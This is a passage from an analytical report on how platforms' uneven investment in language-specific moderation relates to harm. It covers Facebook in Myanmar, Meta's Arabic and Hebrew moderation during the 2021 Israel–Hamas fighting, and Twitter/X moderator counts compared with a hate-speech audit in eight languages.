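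By August 2018 Facebook had about 60 Burmese-speaking moderators, but hate speech was still on the site, partly because the moderators did not search for it. They worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts, sometimes with only a few seconds for each, so a post that nobody reported might never reach them. For years people in Myanmar could report posts only through menus in English. Even reported posts could stay up. Former moderators said they were trained to leave a post up if in doubt. In one case, activists spent six weeks trying to get Facebook to remove a photograph of an aid worker with a caption that called the worker a traitor. Facebook eventually explained that it had rejected their complaints because they had reported the photograph and not the caption.

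Classifiers could have found posts that nobody reported, but Burmese text was unusually hard for software to process. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, explains that most people in the country typed with a font called Zawgyi, which does not follow Unicode, the international standard for storing text. The same Burmese slur can therefore be stored as two different strings of characters, and a classifier trained on one may not recognise the other. Software could fail badly in Burmese. Facebook's automatic translation, which the company said was separate from its hate-speech detection, turned a post that called for the killing of every Rohingya in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook did not create the font problem, but money could have helped, since by late 2018 the company was working on software to convert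 between the fonts.

Some of Facebook's most important decisions did not depend on reading Burmese. On 2 September 2017, during the army's campaign, its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job", using the authorities' term for the Rohingya, which suggests they are foreigners. Facebook banned him almost a year later, in August 2018. Until July 2018, Facebook also made false stories less prominent instead of removing them, so a fluent moderator who recognised a dangerous rumour often could not delete it.

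The army also hid its involvement. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for use in court,
published *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), which examines the army's role in spreading hate speech through 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) summarises the findings that the pages carried about 10,000 posts and that coordinated campaigns on them were part of a broader strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya. Moderators who judge one reported post at a time are unlikely to notice that an army is running what look like independent news pages, so Facebook needed investigators to detect this.

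More Burmese-speaking moderators would probably have removed many of the posts that users reported, but they would have done much less about unreported posts or the army's network.

### Whether ranking spread the hatred

Amnesty International says in *Myanmar*, the summary of its 2022 report, that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya. If Facebook's ranking system did this, the company was adding to the harm as well as failing to stop it.

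The leaked documents make this plausible. Kissane quotes a 2019 memo in which an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant reason why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook. The memo describes the product in general and was written two years after the worst violence in Myanmar. More specific evidence comes from 2014, when Burmese activists worked with Facebook on stickers that users could add to hateful posts to discourage them. According to the activists, the ranking system counted the stickers as engagement, so using them helped the posts spread.

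Nobody outside the company has measured the size of the effect in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy, recommended that the company research how hate speech was distributed there. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification in 2025–26 and gave up because the platforms disclosed too little. Its new test accounts began receiving recommendations for discriminatory content soon after searching for related terms, but this was not a controlled experiment.

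Some hateful posts could have reached a large audience through the account's followers alone. In one post Amnesty cites, a well-known meteorologist with more than 1.5 million followers called for unity against a "common enemy". The post drew 47,000 reactions, nearly 10,000 shares, and comments calling for the "eradication" of the Rohingya. To separate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to know how many people saw such posts because they followed the account, and how many because Facebook recommended them.

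### Whether the violence would have happened anyway

The army would probably have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook. The UN mission found signs of planning well before 25 August 2017, when a Rohingya armed group attacked up to 30 security posts and killed 12 security personnel. By then, commanders had flown two light infantry divisions into Rakhine State and armed local men. The campaign that followed partly or completely destroyed at least 392 villages, and the mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. The army had used similar methods against other minorities for decades, and large expulsions of Rohingya took place in the 1970s and 1990s, before Facebook existed.

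The 2012 violence is a useful comparison because hardly anyone was online. At least 192 people died, and more than 140,000 fled their homes. The mission concluded that political parties, monks and officials had stirred up hatred for months through publications, rallies and boycotts. The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation quoted by Amnesty, noted inflammatory posts at the time but thought too few people used the internet for the posts to be decisive.

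Facebook could still have made the violence of 2017 worse. In some villages, Rakhine men joined soldiers in looting, burning and killing, and years of hateful posts may have made them more willing to take part. The army also became more popular with the Buddhist majority, which may have lowered the political risk of the campaign. These effects are plausible, but the mission did not measure them. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", according to Time. In its written report five months later, the mission more cautiously described that role as "significant" and called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence.

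BSR did not carry out that examination. Its assessment says the relationship between posts and offline harm "is not fully understood", and Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) says the assessment "neatly sidesteps" the difficult questions the mission had raised. Amnesty concludes more firmly that Meta substantially increased the risk of mass violence, but it is applying a standard for corporate responsibility under which a company can contribute to an abuse that would have happened without the company's involvement. So Amnesty could be right about Meta's responsibility even if perfect moderation would not have stopped the army.

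The Mandalay riots are better evidence that moderation could have saved lives. In July 2014 a false rumour spread online that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman. Wirathu, a nationalist monk with a large following, shared it on Facebook with a call for Burmans to be ready, and four days of violence followed. A moderator with the authority to remove the rumour could have slowed its spread. The same probably applies to the posts about Meareg, if they helped the killers identify a target. The war in Tigray was a struggle for power between armed forces, and deleting posts is much less likely to have prevented it. If this is right, an investment gap should be more closely related to riots and attacks on individuals than to planned military campaigns, although the campaigns made these cases famous.

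### Similar gaps without mass violence

Reuters looked for ignored warnings in Myanmar after 700,000 people had fled. Activists in countries with less violence may have sent Facebook similar warnings, but nobody had much reason to investigate them.

The gap was common. In 2019 Facebook offered its service in 111 languages but had translated its rules into only 41. Treating missing rules as a warning of mass violence would have flagged the other 70 languages that year. There are no matching figures for violence, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem of false alarms. Suppose that mass violence followed among speakers of 7 of the 70 languages without translated rules and 1 of the 41 languages with them. The gap would be informative, because the risk would be about four times as high where the rules were missing, but 63 of the 70 warnings would be false.

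Myanmar also had false alarms. The shortage of moderators was extreme in 2015, but no comparable outbreak of violence followed that year. A warning sign that lasts for years can help identify a dangerous country without indicating when violence will break out.

Other neglected countries are hard to classify. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* reports that in Afghanistan Facebook had no bank of local slurs to build filters from. Kissane quotes an internal study that estimated Facebook took action on 0.23% of hate speech there, roughly a tenth of the company's overall estimate. Afghanistan had a great deal of violence, so it would count as a success for a ranking by investment gap, but the war there began long before Facebook existed. In the Philippines, Facebook's engineers could not flag words in Tagalog when they tried to detect domestic workers' reports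 of abuse. The country had no ethnic massacre on Myanmar's scale in those years, but thousands of people died in the government's war on drugs, so it is a false alarm only under some definitions of mass violence.

A better forecast might combine the investment gap with political risk. Facebook's own ratings showed both in Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia in 2020. War began in Ethiopia that November. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and a civil war followed. Pakistan suffered militant attacks but nothing on that scale. Two out of three is a good record for such a rare outcome, but the risk rating alone may have been enough to predict both wars. Nobody can check this without Facebook's ratings for other countries.

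There seems to be no published study that ranks countries by moderator or classifier coverage and then compares later mass violence, accounting for earlier conflict. Such a study would be difficult because companies rarely publish staffing by language outside the European Union and mass violence is too rare to provide many cases. Milder outcomes, such as the number of riots or the prevalence of incitement, would provide more data.

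False alarms matter less if the response is cheap. Reuters found that moderators in Kuala Lumpur earned $850 to $1,000 a month, so wages for a team of 60 would be $600,000 to $720,000 a year. A team of that size for each of the 70 languages without translated rules would have cost about $43–50 million in wages, or roughly 0.3% of Facebook's net income in 2017. Recruitment, management and contractors' fees would add to this, and wages vary between countries. But moderators in a peaceful country would still have ordinary abuse to remove, so the money would not be wasted. A high rate of false alarms would be a much stronger objection to a drastic measure, such as blocking Facebook in a whole country.

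### What Facebook added in Myanmar

Facebook acknowledged in November 2018 that it had not done enough before that year. Warofka writes that the company had added 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers, a team of engineers and policy staff for Myanmar, and a system that showed suspected graphic or dehumanising material to fewer people while staff reviewed it. In August 2018 it also banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network. Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* says BSR's recommendations informed "significant investments" in moderation and other safeguards.

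Facebook's evidence of improvement in Myanmar is about detection. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech there, and its own systems had found 63% of them before any user complained. That share was up from 13% at the end of 2017, and by 2021 Facebook was claiming 98%, according to Kissane. Like the company's worldwide figures, these leave out the hate speech it missed, so they show that software found a larger share of what Facebook acted on, but not that users saw less hate speech. Under pressure to act, Facebook also mistakenly removed some legitimate speech.

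In the most recent outside test, Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 132 posts (57%) were gone. The researchers then reported the remaining 100, and Facebook removed 3. It removed another 13 after appeals, which left 84 of the original posts (36%) online.

This looks much better than what Reuters found in 2018, when the vast majority of its examples were still online, but the two samples are not comparable. Reuters collected material that had already stayed up, some of it for years, while Human Rights Myanmar followed each post from the time it found it. The newer sample is not representative either, because the researchers reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out. Users may also have deleted some of the 132 posts that disappeared themselves.

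The timing of the rejections suggests that there may still be too few people to review Burmese posts. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that software closed cases when they reached a deadline, whether or not anyone had looked at them, though it cannot rule out other explanations such as batch processing. Meta had decided in January 2025 to remove less content worldwide, so posts may have stayed up because of that policy rather than a lack of Burmese-speaking staff. Running the same test in English at the same time would help to distinguish the effects of policy from those of understaffing.

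## Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram in 2021

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, people mainly complained that Facebook left dangerous posts up. When Israel and Hamas fought in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were taking harmless posts down, while Hebrew posts that broke the rules seem to have been more likely to stay up. Meta had different kinds of investment gaps in the two languages, and the errors differed too.

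The fighting followed protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Hamas fired rockets into Israel, Israel bombed Gaza, and a ceasefire largely ended the violence on 21 May. That September the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent study of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar. A year later BSR published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

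### What BSR could measure

BSR interviewed Meta staff and people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere who were affected by the company's decisions. It also examined internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from the region, along with individual removals and account restrictions. It published almost no figures because it judged the data too unreliable to disclose in detail.

Meta estimated the prevalence of rule-breaking content only for whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, and not for Israel or Palestine, so BSR could not work out how much content Meta should have removed. BSR's comparisons adjust for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for how often each group broke the rules. If posts in one language broke the rules more often, moderators would probably review more posts in that language and make more mistakes per user, even if they were equally skilled in both languages.

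The evidence is better for wrongful removals, which users can appeal, than for missed violations. Meta had no measure of the violations it missed, so BSR relied on internal documents and interviews to conclude that Meta missed more in Hebrew than in Arabic.

### Why the errors differed

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech | In use | None that worked |
| Moderators | May not have known the dialect of the posts they received | Fluent and familiar with the context, but some left just before May |
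| Error more common than in the other language | Wrongful removal, per user | Missed violations |

Meta left up some posts that broke its rules and wrongly removed others in both Arabic and Hebrew. For example, it left up some Arabic incitement against Israelis and wrongly removed some Israeli posts. It also had too few moderators in either language to handle the surge in cases, which reached ten times the usual number on peak days.

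The lack of a working Hebrew classifier explains part of the difference. Meta's systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew before anyone reported them. More detection usually leads to more removals, including some mistaken ones. For Hebrew, Meta had to rely more on users' reports, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

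Dialects probably made the Arabic errors worse. Spoken Arabic varies greatly between countries. The Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, notes that the dialects also differ from Modern Standard Arabic, the written form that developers use to train language software. A native Arabic speaker moderating a post from Gaza could still misunderstand the Palestinian dialect or the local politics. Hebrew is more uniform and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew moderators were much less likely to have this problem.

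Meta trained its classifiers on moderators' decisions, so moderators' mistakes could then spread to the classifiers. If moderators repeatedly mark a harmless Palestinian expression as praise for terrorism, the classifier will learn to flag it in other people's posts. Palestinian Arabic is also less common than some other dialects, so the training data would probably contain fewer correct examples to offset the incorrect ones.

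BSR described poor routing of Arabic dialects as a possible cause that Meta should investigate. Leaked Facebook documents from before the May 2021 fighting make this explanation more convincing and show that the company had been warned about this type of error. According to MPR News, the documents describe largely unskilled moderators, most of them Moroccan, who struggled with the roughly 30 dialects and sometimes used Google Translate. One document recommended that the company hire from less-represented countries and assign moderators only dialects they knew.

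### Errors that language skills would not have fixed

Meta bans praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, partly because of US law on terrorism. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza, and the rule made no exception for praise of its work as a government. If someone in Gaza thanked Hamas for repairing a road, a moderator who fully understood the post might still have had to remove it. The removal would not count as over-enforcement, because the post broke a rule. The American election posts were the opposite case, since the rules allowed them even though they were harmful.

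The same emphasis on terrorism affects Arabic speakers elsewhere. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), by the EU's human rights agency (FRA), finds that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

Penalties under Meta's rule were particularly severe. A wrongful removal also put a "strike" on the user's account, and enough strikes made later posts less visible. Users who did not appeal kept the strikes, so one wrong decision could affect many harmless posts.

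In another case, an outsourced Meta worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, then disappeared from searches for the hashtag. Having a second person check additions to the list might have prevented this, but better dialect data would not have.

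Many users also said that their posts were reaching fewer people. False strikes may have contributed, as may two causes unrelated to Arabic. An Instagram fault stopped people worldwide from resharing posts in their stories on 5 and 6 May, and during the crisis Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine.

BSR found no evidence that Meta had intended to treat Palestinians worse, and called the bias unintentional. Rights groups welcomed the report in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate" censorship of Palestinians. The gaps BSR describes could have led to worse treatment of Palestinians without anyone intending it, so the treatment alone cannot show whether Meta acted deliberately.

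### What the 77% figure means

The most widely quoted figure for wrongful removal in Arabic, 77%, also comes from the leaked documents. Published accounts disagree about what it measures. MPR News reports that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, attribute the figure to algorithms that wrongly deleted nonviolent content.

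The 77% figure probably means that 77% of the posts Facebook flagged or removed as terrorist content were harmless, a precision of 23%. It can't mean that Facebook removed 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, because that would have taken down most of the Arabic-language site. The documents also show that Facebook had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The two figures can both be right, because users chose which removals to appeal, and those removals may have been made under any rule, not only the one on terrorism.

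A classifier can judge most posts correctly and still have a precision of 23%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million posts support terrorism. A classifier that catches half of them and wrongly removes one in 600 of the harmless posts would have a precision of about 23%.

| | No classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist posts left up | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 0 | 1,665 |
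| Share of removals that are wrong | – | 77% |

The classifier removes 1,665 harmless posts along with 500 terrorist ones, so it reduces total harm only if leaving up a terrorist post is more than 3.3 times as bad as removing a harmless one. That is easy to believe for a video that recruits bombers, but much harder to believe for a post that only praises a banned group. Facebook could avoid many of the wrongful removals by having moderators who know the dialect review flagged posts first.

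Spending on a poorly trained classifier can therefore increase harm, which complicates predictions based on investment. A ranking based on whether Meta had a working hostile-speech classifier would have rated Arabic as better served than Hebrew in 2021. It would have correctly predicted which language had more missed violations, but not which had more wrongful removals. A researcher who counted only harmful posts left online would have judged the ranking correct. A better ranking would also account for who labelled the training data and how accurate the classifier was in each dialect.

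Poor training can also cause both errors at once. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, helped Politico review some of the leaked documents and concluded that Facebook's AI was failing to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content in Arabic. Arabic speakers could therefore have harmless posts removed and still see a great deal of abuse.

### Dialects in four other cases

BSR studied one crisis at one company, while *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) covers several platforms and four low-resource languages: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages from the Andes. The 18-month study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, included a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviews with 69 people, including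 moderators, company policy staff and digital rights experts. The researchers also held roundtables with 39 specialists in language technology and related fields.

| Language group | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech | Worried about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% | 82% | 78% |
| Quechua | 42% | 77% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 77% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | 22% | 76% | 50% |

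Respondents in all four groups were almost equally worried about hate speech, but Tamil respondents were 2.6 times as likely as Kiswahili respondents to have had content removed or restricted. Survey questions about hate speech alone would not have revealed the largest difference between them.

The survey can't show how many of these removals were wrong. Kiswahili respondents mainly said they had broken the rules, while about two-thirds of the affected Tamil respondents thought the platform wanted to silence them. The sample averaged only about 140 people per language. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, which had no English-speaking comparison group.

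The interviews suggest how wrongful removals happen. Companies often assign moderators content from a whole region, so a Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf. Moderators described having to review 700 to 1,000 items a day and said the dialect test after their training was easy to pass. Some people reviewing Tamil posts saw only a machine translation into English and did not know what the original language was.

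For Quechua, the complaints were more often about missed violations. One company representative said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Former moderators said harmful posts stayed up when the insults had no Spanish equivalent, and some users posted in Quechua because they expected nobody to moderate it. The high removal rate among Quechua respondents may partly reflect their Spanish posts, since the survey grouped people by language community rather than by the language of each post.

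The Kiswahili results count against the dialect explanation. Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, partly because contractors wanted to avoid arranging visas for Tanzanians, yet Kiswahili respondents reported the fewest removals. A dialect mismatch may do more harm when people discuss a war or a banned organisation, as Arabic speakers often did, but the study does not test this.

Wrongful removals can also make classifiers less useful. To avoid filters, Maghrebi users writing about Gaza replaced words with a watermelon emoji, a symbol for Palestine, or left the dots off Arabic letters. Classifiers trained on ordinary text handle these changes badly. Once many users disguise harmless posts, the disguise is no longer good evidence that a post breaks the rules.

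### What Meta has changed

In September 2022 Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and said it would assess another six. It declined to fund public research into how platforms should apply counter-terrorism law. Lawfare reports that Meta preferred to rely on its own lawyers.

Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented in its final update. Four of them were already in place by September 2022, and Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. The most relevant change is a system, launched in November 2024, that identifies the dialect of Arabic posts and sends them to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates before or after the launch. Because of limited resources, it also decided not to track the prevalence of hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic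 posts.

The war that began in October 2023 tested BSR's diagnosis before the dialect system existed. By September, Meta had told the Oversight Board that it had a working Hebrew classifier. But the Middle East Institute reports that soon after 7 October the company admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. A year later, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 complained in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still over-moderating content about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew speech was "running rampant". If the group is right, the same errors recurred in the languages where BSR had found them. That would support a forecast based on the type of investment gap, although a campaign group's assessment is weaker evidence than measured error rates.

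Meta has since begun to replace many moderators with AI systems. Wrongful restrictions also occur in countries where it invests heavily. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions that affected an American protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida and President Lula's campaign in Brazil. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

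The risk may still be greater in other languages. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. But the average could improve even if moderation in Arabic got worse. If Arabic accounted for 5% of decisions and started with the same error rate as other languages, and its errors doubled while errors elsewhere fell by 19%, total errors would still fall by 13%.

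## Twitter's moderators and hate speech in eight languages

Outsiders have figures on both company investment and harm for Twitter, which became X in 2023. European law requires the company to publish how many moderators work in each language. Researchers have measured how much hate speech people posted in eight languages on one day, and how much of it later disappeared. Most of the evidence comes from a 2025 study of staffing and a 2026 audit of hate speech. Manuel Tonneau, a researcher at Oxford, worked on both. Some languages had far fewer moderators than others relative to the amount of content, but hate speech was not clearly more common or more persistent in those languages.

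### Moderators relative to content

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* covers YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. The researchers took moderator counts from DSA transparency reports between summer 2023 and autumn 2024 and averaged them for each platform. If a platform did not list an official EU language, they counted zero moderators for that language.

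Platforms do not publish how much people post in each language, so the researchers estimated it. For Twitter they used all 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its errors using labels from native speakers. The comparison of moderators with content covers only these two platforms, and the other four appear only in the counts of languages with and without moderators.

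The measure compares each language with English:

relative allocation = (moderators ÷ posts in the language) ÷ (moderators ÷ posts in English)

X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. Portuguese had 9% of that rate, or about 2.4 moderators per million posts, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%, or about 1.9. The 7.5% average for the "Global South" on X is based on these three languages. On YouTube, where the average was 55%, most EU languages had more moderators relative to content than English did, but Spanish and Portuguese had fewer.

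A ratio to English cannot show whether any language had enough moderators, since English's 27 per million may be too few. The ratio can also make a company look generous if it hires one person for a small language. On X, only German and Bulgarian had a higher allocation than English. Bulgarian had about as many moderators as Italian, although there were 78 times as many Italian posts.

The study also estimates how many people in the EU used a platform that listed no moderator for their national language: 16 million on X (14% of its EU users), 8 million on LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million on Snapchat (7%). Not all of these people were posting without oversight, since the languages X left uncovered made up an average of only 31% of tweets in the countries concerned.

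### Who counts as an English moderator

X's first DSA report, from late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators, all of them as English speakers. Zhong's *Report shows that Twitter only has a handful of moderators* gives the numbers for some other languages: 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish, 12 for Arabic and 2 for Italian. The count covers X's worldwide team, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* points out, so it makes sense to compare it with worldwide tweets.

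Counting every moderator as an English speaker makes English look slightly better served than it was. But fewer than 10% of the moderators mainly spoke another language, so excluding them from the English count would raise an allocation from 7.5% to at most 8.3%.

The same problem is much larger at Meta. The *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* from INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, reproduces the counts that Meta, TikTok and YouTube published between December 2024 and February 2025. The table shows these counts alongside the main languages of X's moderators, taken from X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2025, its last before the EU's common format.

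| Language | X | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| German | 69 | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| French | 67 | 630 | 509 | 276 |
| Spanish | 15 | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 2,088 | 160 | 264 |
| Italian | 1 | 427 | 290 | 175 |

By an earlier count, Meta appears to have had 15 Spanish moderators for every English one. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Meta's first report in the common format, published in February 2026, listed all the company's moderators as proficient in English and 4% as working only in English. English went from one of Meta's thinly staffed languages to its best staffed, a shift that the change in counting alone could explain. X's February 2026 report listed slightly more English speakers than moderators.

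X's total number of moderators fell by 44% between its 2023 report and the one for mid-2025, from 2,294 to 1,275. The number for French rose from 52 to 67, while German fell from 81 to 69, Spanish fell from 20 to 15, and Arabic was no longer listed. X also counts people who speak a language as their second, which adds as many as 41 moderators for Spanish and 22 for Portuguese. Portuguese therefore had between 5 and 27 moderators, depending on how many second-language speakers are included.

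### Hate speech on one day

The audit by Tonneau and colleagues measures harm without relying on user complaints or the company's own figures, so it avoids much of the recording bias that affects the Facebook cases. The researchers started with tweets from 21 September 2022, the same day of tweets that the staffing study used. Another team had collected the tweets about ten minutes after they were posted, before moderators had much time to act.

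For each of eight languages, the auditors drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted toward tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies and shares. They did the same for English tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's rules at the time. Insults and swearing counted as offensive but not hateful unless they attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality.

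In February 2023 the researchers checked which tweets were still available. They counted a tweet as removed if it had been deleted or if Twitter had suspended the account. This count includes tweets that users deleted themselves, so it is an upper limit on how many Twitter removed. Counting only tweets from suspended accounts gives a lower limit.

| Language | Hateful tweets per 10,000 | Hateful tweets found | Removed | Of which account suspended |
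|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 181 | 20% | 9% |
| Turkish | 50 | 151 | 23% | 5% |
| Spanish | 32 | 97 | 18% | 6% |
| Arabic | 25 | 76 | 22% | 13% |
| German | 25 | 74 | 16% | 9% |
| English | 19 | 58 | 26% | 12% |
| Indonesian | 12 | 37 | 24% | 16% |
| Portuguese | 11 | 32 | 9% | 3% |

*The suspension column is a share of all hateful tweets, not of the removed ones.*

Averaged across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see about one hateful tweet a day in French, but only about one every five days in Portuguese. This assumes a chronological feed. A feed that promotes divisive posts would probably show more.

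The definition of hate speech also affects its measured prevalence and can change how languages rank. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed tweets from the same day but also counted attacks on political groups as hate. By that definition, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, about four times the audit's figure, because such attacks accounted for up to two-thirds of German hate speech. They accounted for none of the hate speech in Arabic.

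Twitter removed few hateful tweets in any language. After five months, only 20% were gone, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to be removed than other hateful tweets. Popular hateful tweets weren't removed more often either, and if anything, the most popular were the least likely to be removed.

Twitter was sold in late October 2022, between the two checks. The researchers attribute most of the enforcement to the old moderation team, which stayed for roughly the first month. They also found that the new owner's reinstatement of banned accounts did not affect the results.

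### Whether removal differed by language

The removal rates range from 9% in Portuguese (3 of 32 tweets) to 26% in English (15 of 58). But the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 3–24% for Portuguese and 16–38% for English.

For each of the eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues estimated how much more likely a hateful tweet was to disappear than a similar tweet without hate. In their main test, which compared all eight languages together, this gap did not vary between languages by more than chance could explain (p = 0.15, which means that differences at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time if there were no real difference).

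That is weak evidence of equal treatment. For most comparisons between two languages, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was about 18 to 26 percentage points. If Twitter had removed 30% of hateful tweets in one language and 20% in another, the audit would probably have missed the difference. A version of the test with further controls and a third of the tweets found significant variation (p = 0.03), as did a test of account suspensions. The researchers could not attribute the variation to a particular language in either case.

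Moderators could read the tweets from all four English-speaking countries, yet removal rates still ranged from 8% in Nigeria to 19% in India. These numbers are small too, and the variation was only marginally significant. But a gap of this size between two languages may have nothing to do with whether moderators could read the tweets.

Sixteen percent of hateful German tweets had disappeared, a smaller share than in any other language except Portuguese, even though German had more moderators relative to its volume of content than English. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) also required large platforms to remove illegal content, including hate speech, or risk fines of up to €50 million, but Tonneau and colleagues found that removal was no higher in German than in languages without such a law.

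Germany's fines against Facebook and Telegram may have been aimed at the wrong failures, since neither was for leaving hate speech online. Germany fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints, and Telegram just over €5 million for lacking a proper complaints channel and a legal representative.

However, the comparison is a poor test of the law. It rests on 74 tweets, some of which probably came from Austria or Switzerland, and hate speech under Twitter's rules is not always illegal in Germany. Twitter could also block a tweet in Germany alone, which a worldwide check might miss. Studies of what happened when the law came in can better measure its effect.

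### Six languages compared

X's first DSA report lists the number of moderators for six of the eight languages, but not for Turkish or Indonesian. If harm is greater where companies invest less, languages with more moderators should have less hate speech and higher removal rates.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table ranks the six languages from most to least.

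| Language | Moderators | Hateful share of tweets | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| German | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| French | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Spanish | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Arabic | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Portuguese most likely ranks fourth, but this is an inference because Zhong does not give a Portuguese count. The other numbers imply at most 56 Portuguese-language moderators, close to the French total. In the staffing study, Portuguese has slightly more moderators per post than Spanish.

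For six languages, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 210. English ranks first for moderators and fifth for hate speech, so its squared difference is 4² = 16. The six squared differences add up to 46, so the correlation between moderators and hate speech is 1 − 276/210, or about −0.3. The same calculation gives about +0.1 for moderators and removal.

Both correlations are in the predicted direction, but both are weak. With only six languages, a correlation would have to be about −0.83 or lower to pass the usual 5% test. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.3 or lower would still occur about 28% of the time. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of −0.3 runs from −0.9 to +0.7, which includes both a very strong relationship in the predicted direction and a fairly strong one in the opposite direction.

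Small changes to the moderator ranking also change the results. If Portuguese came third, fifth or sixth, the correlation with hate speech could range from −0.6 to +0.1, and the correlation with removal from 0 to +0.5. Ranking languages by moderators per tweet, which is a closer measure of an investment gap, puts German ahead of English and lowers the correlation with removal from +0.1 to −0.1.

However, the removal rate may be the wrong outcome to measure. Twitter suspended 27% of Arabic-language users in the sample, compared with 11% of English-language users and 2% of Spanish-language users. Arabic users who had posted hate speech were less likely to lose their accounts than the rest (12% against 27%). Many of the suspended accounts probably belonged to spammers, so Arabic's fairly high removal rate is weak evidence of how Twitter dealt with hate speech.

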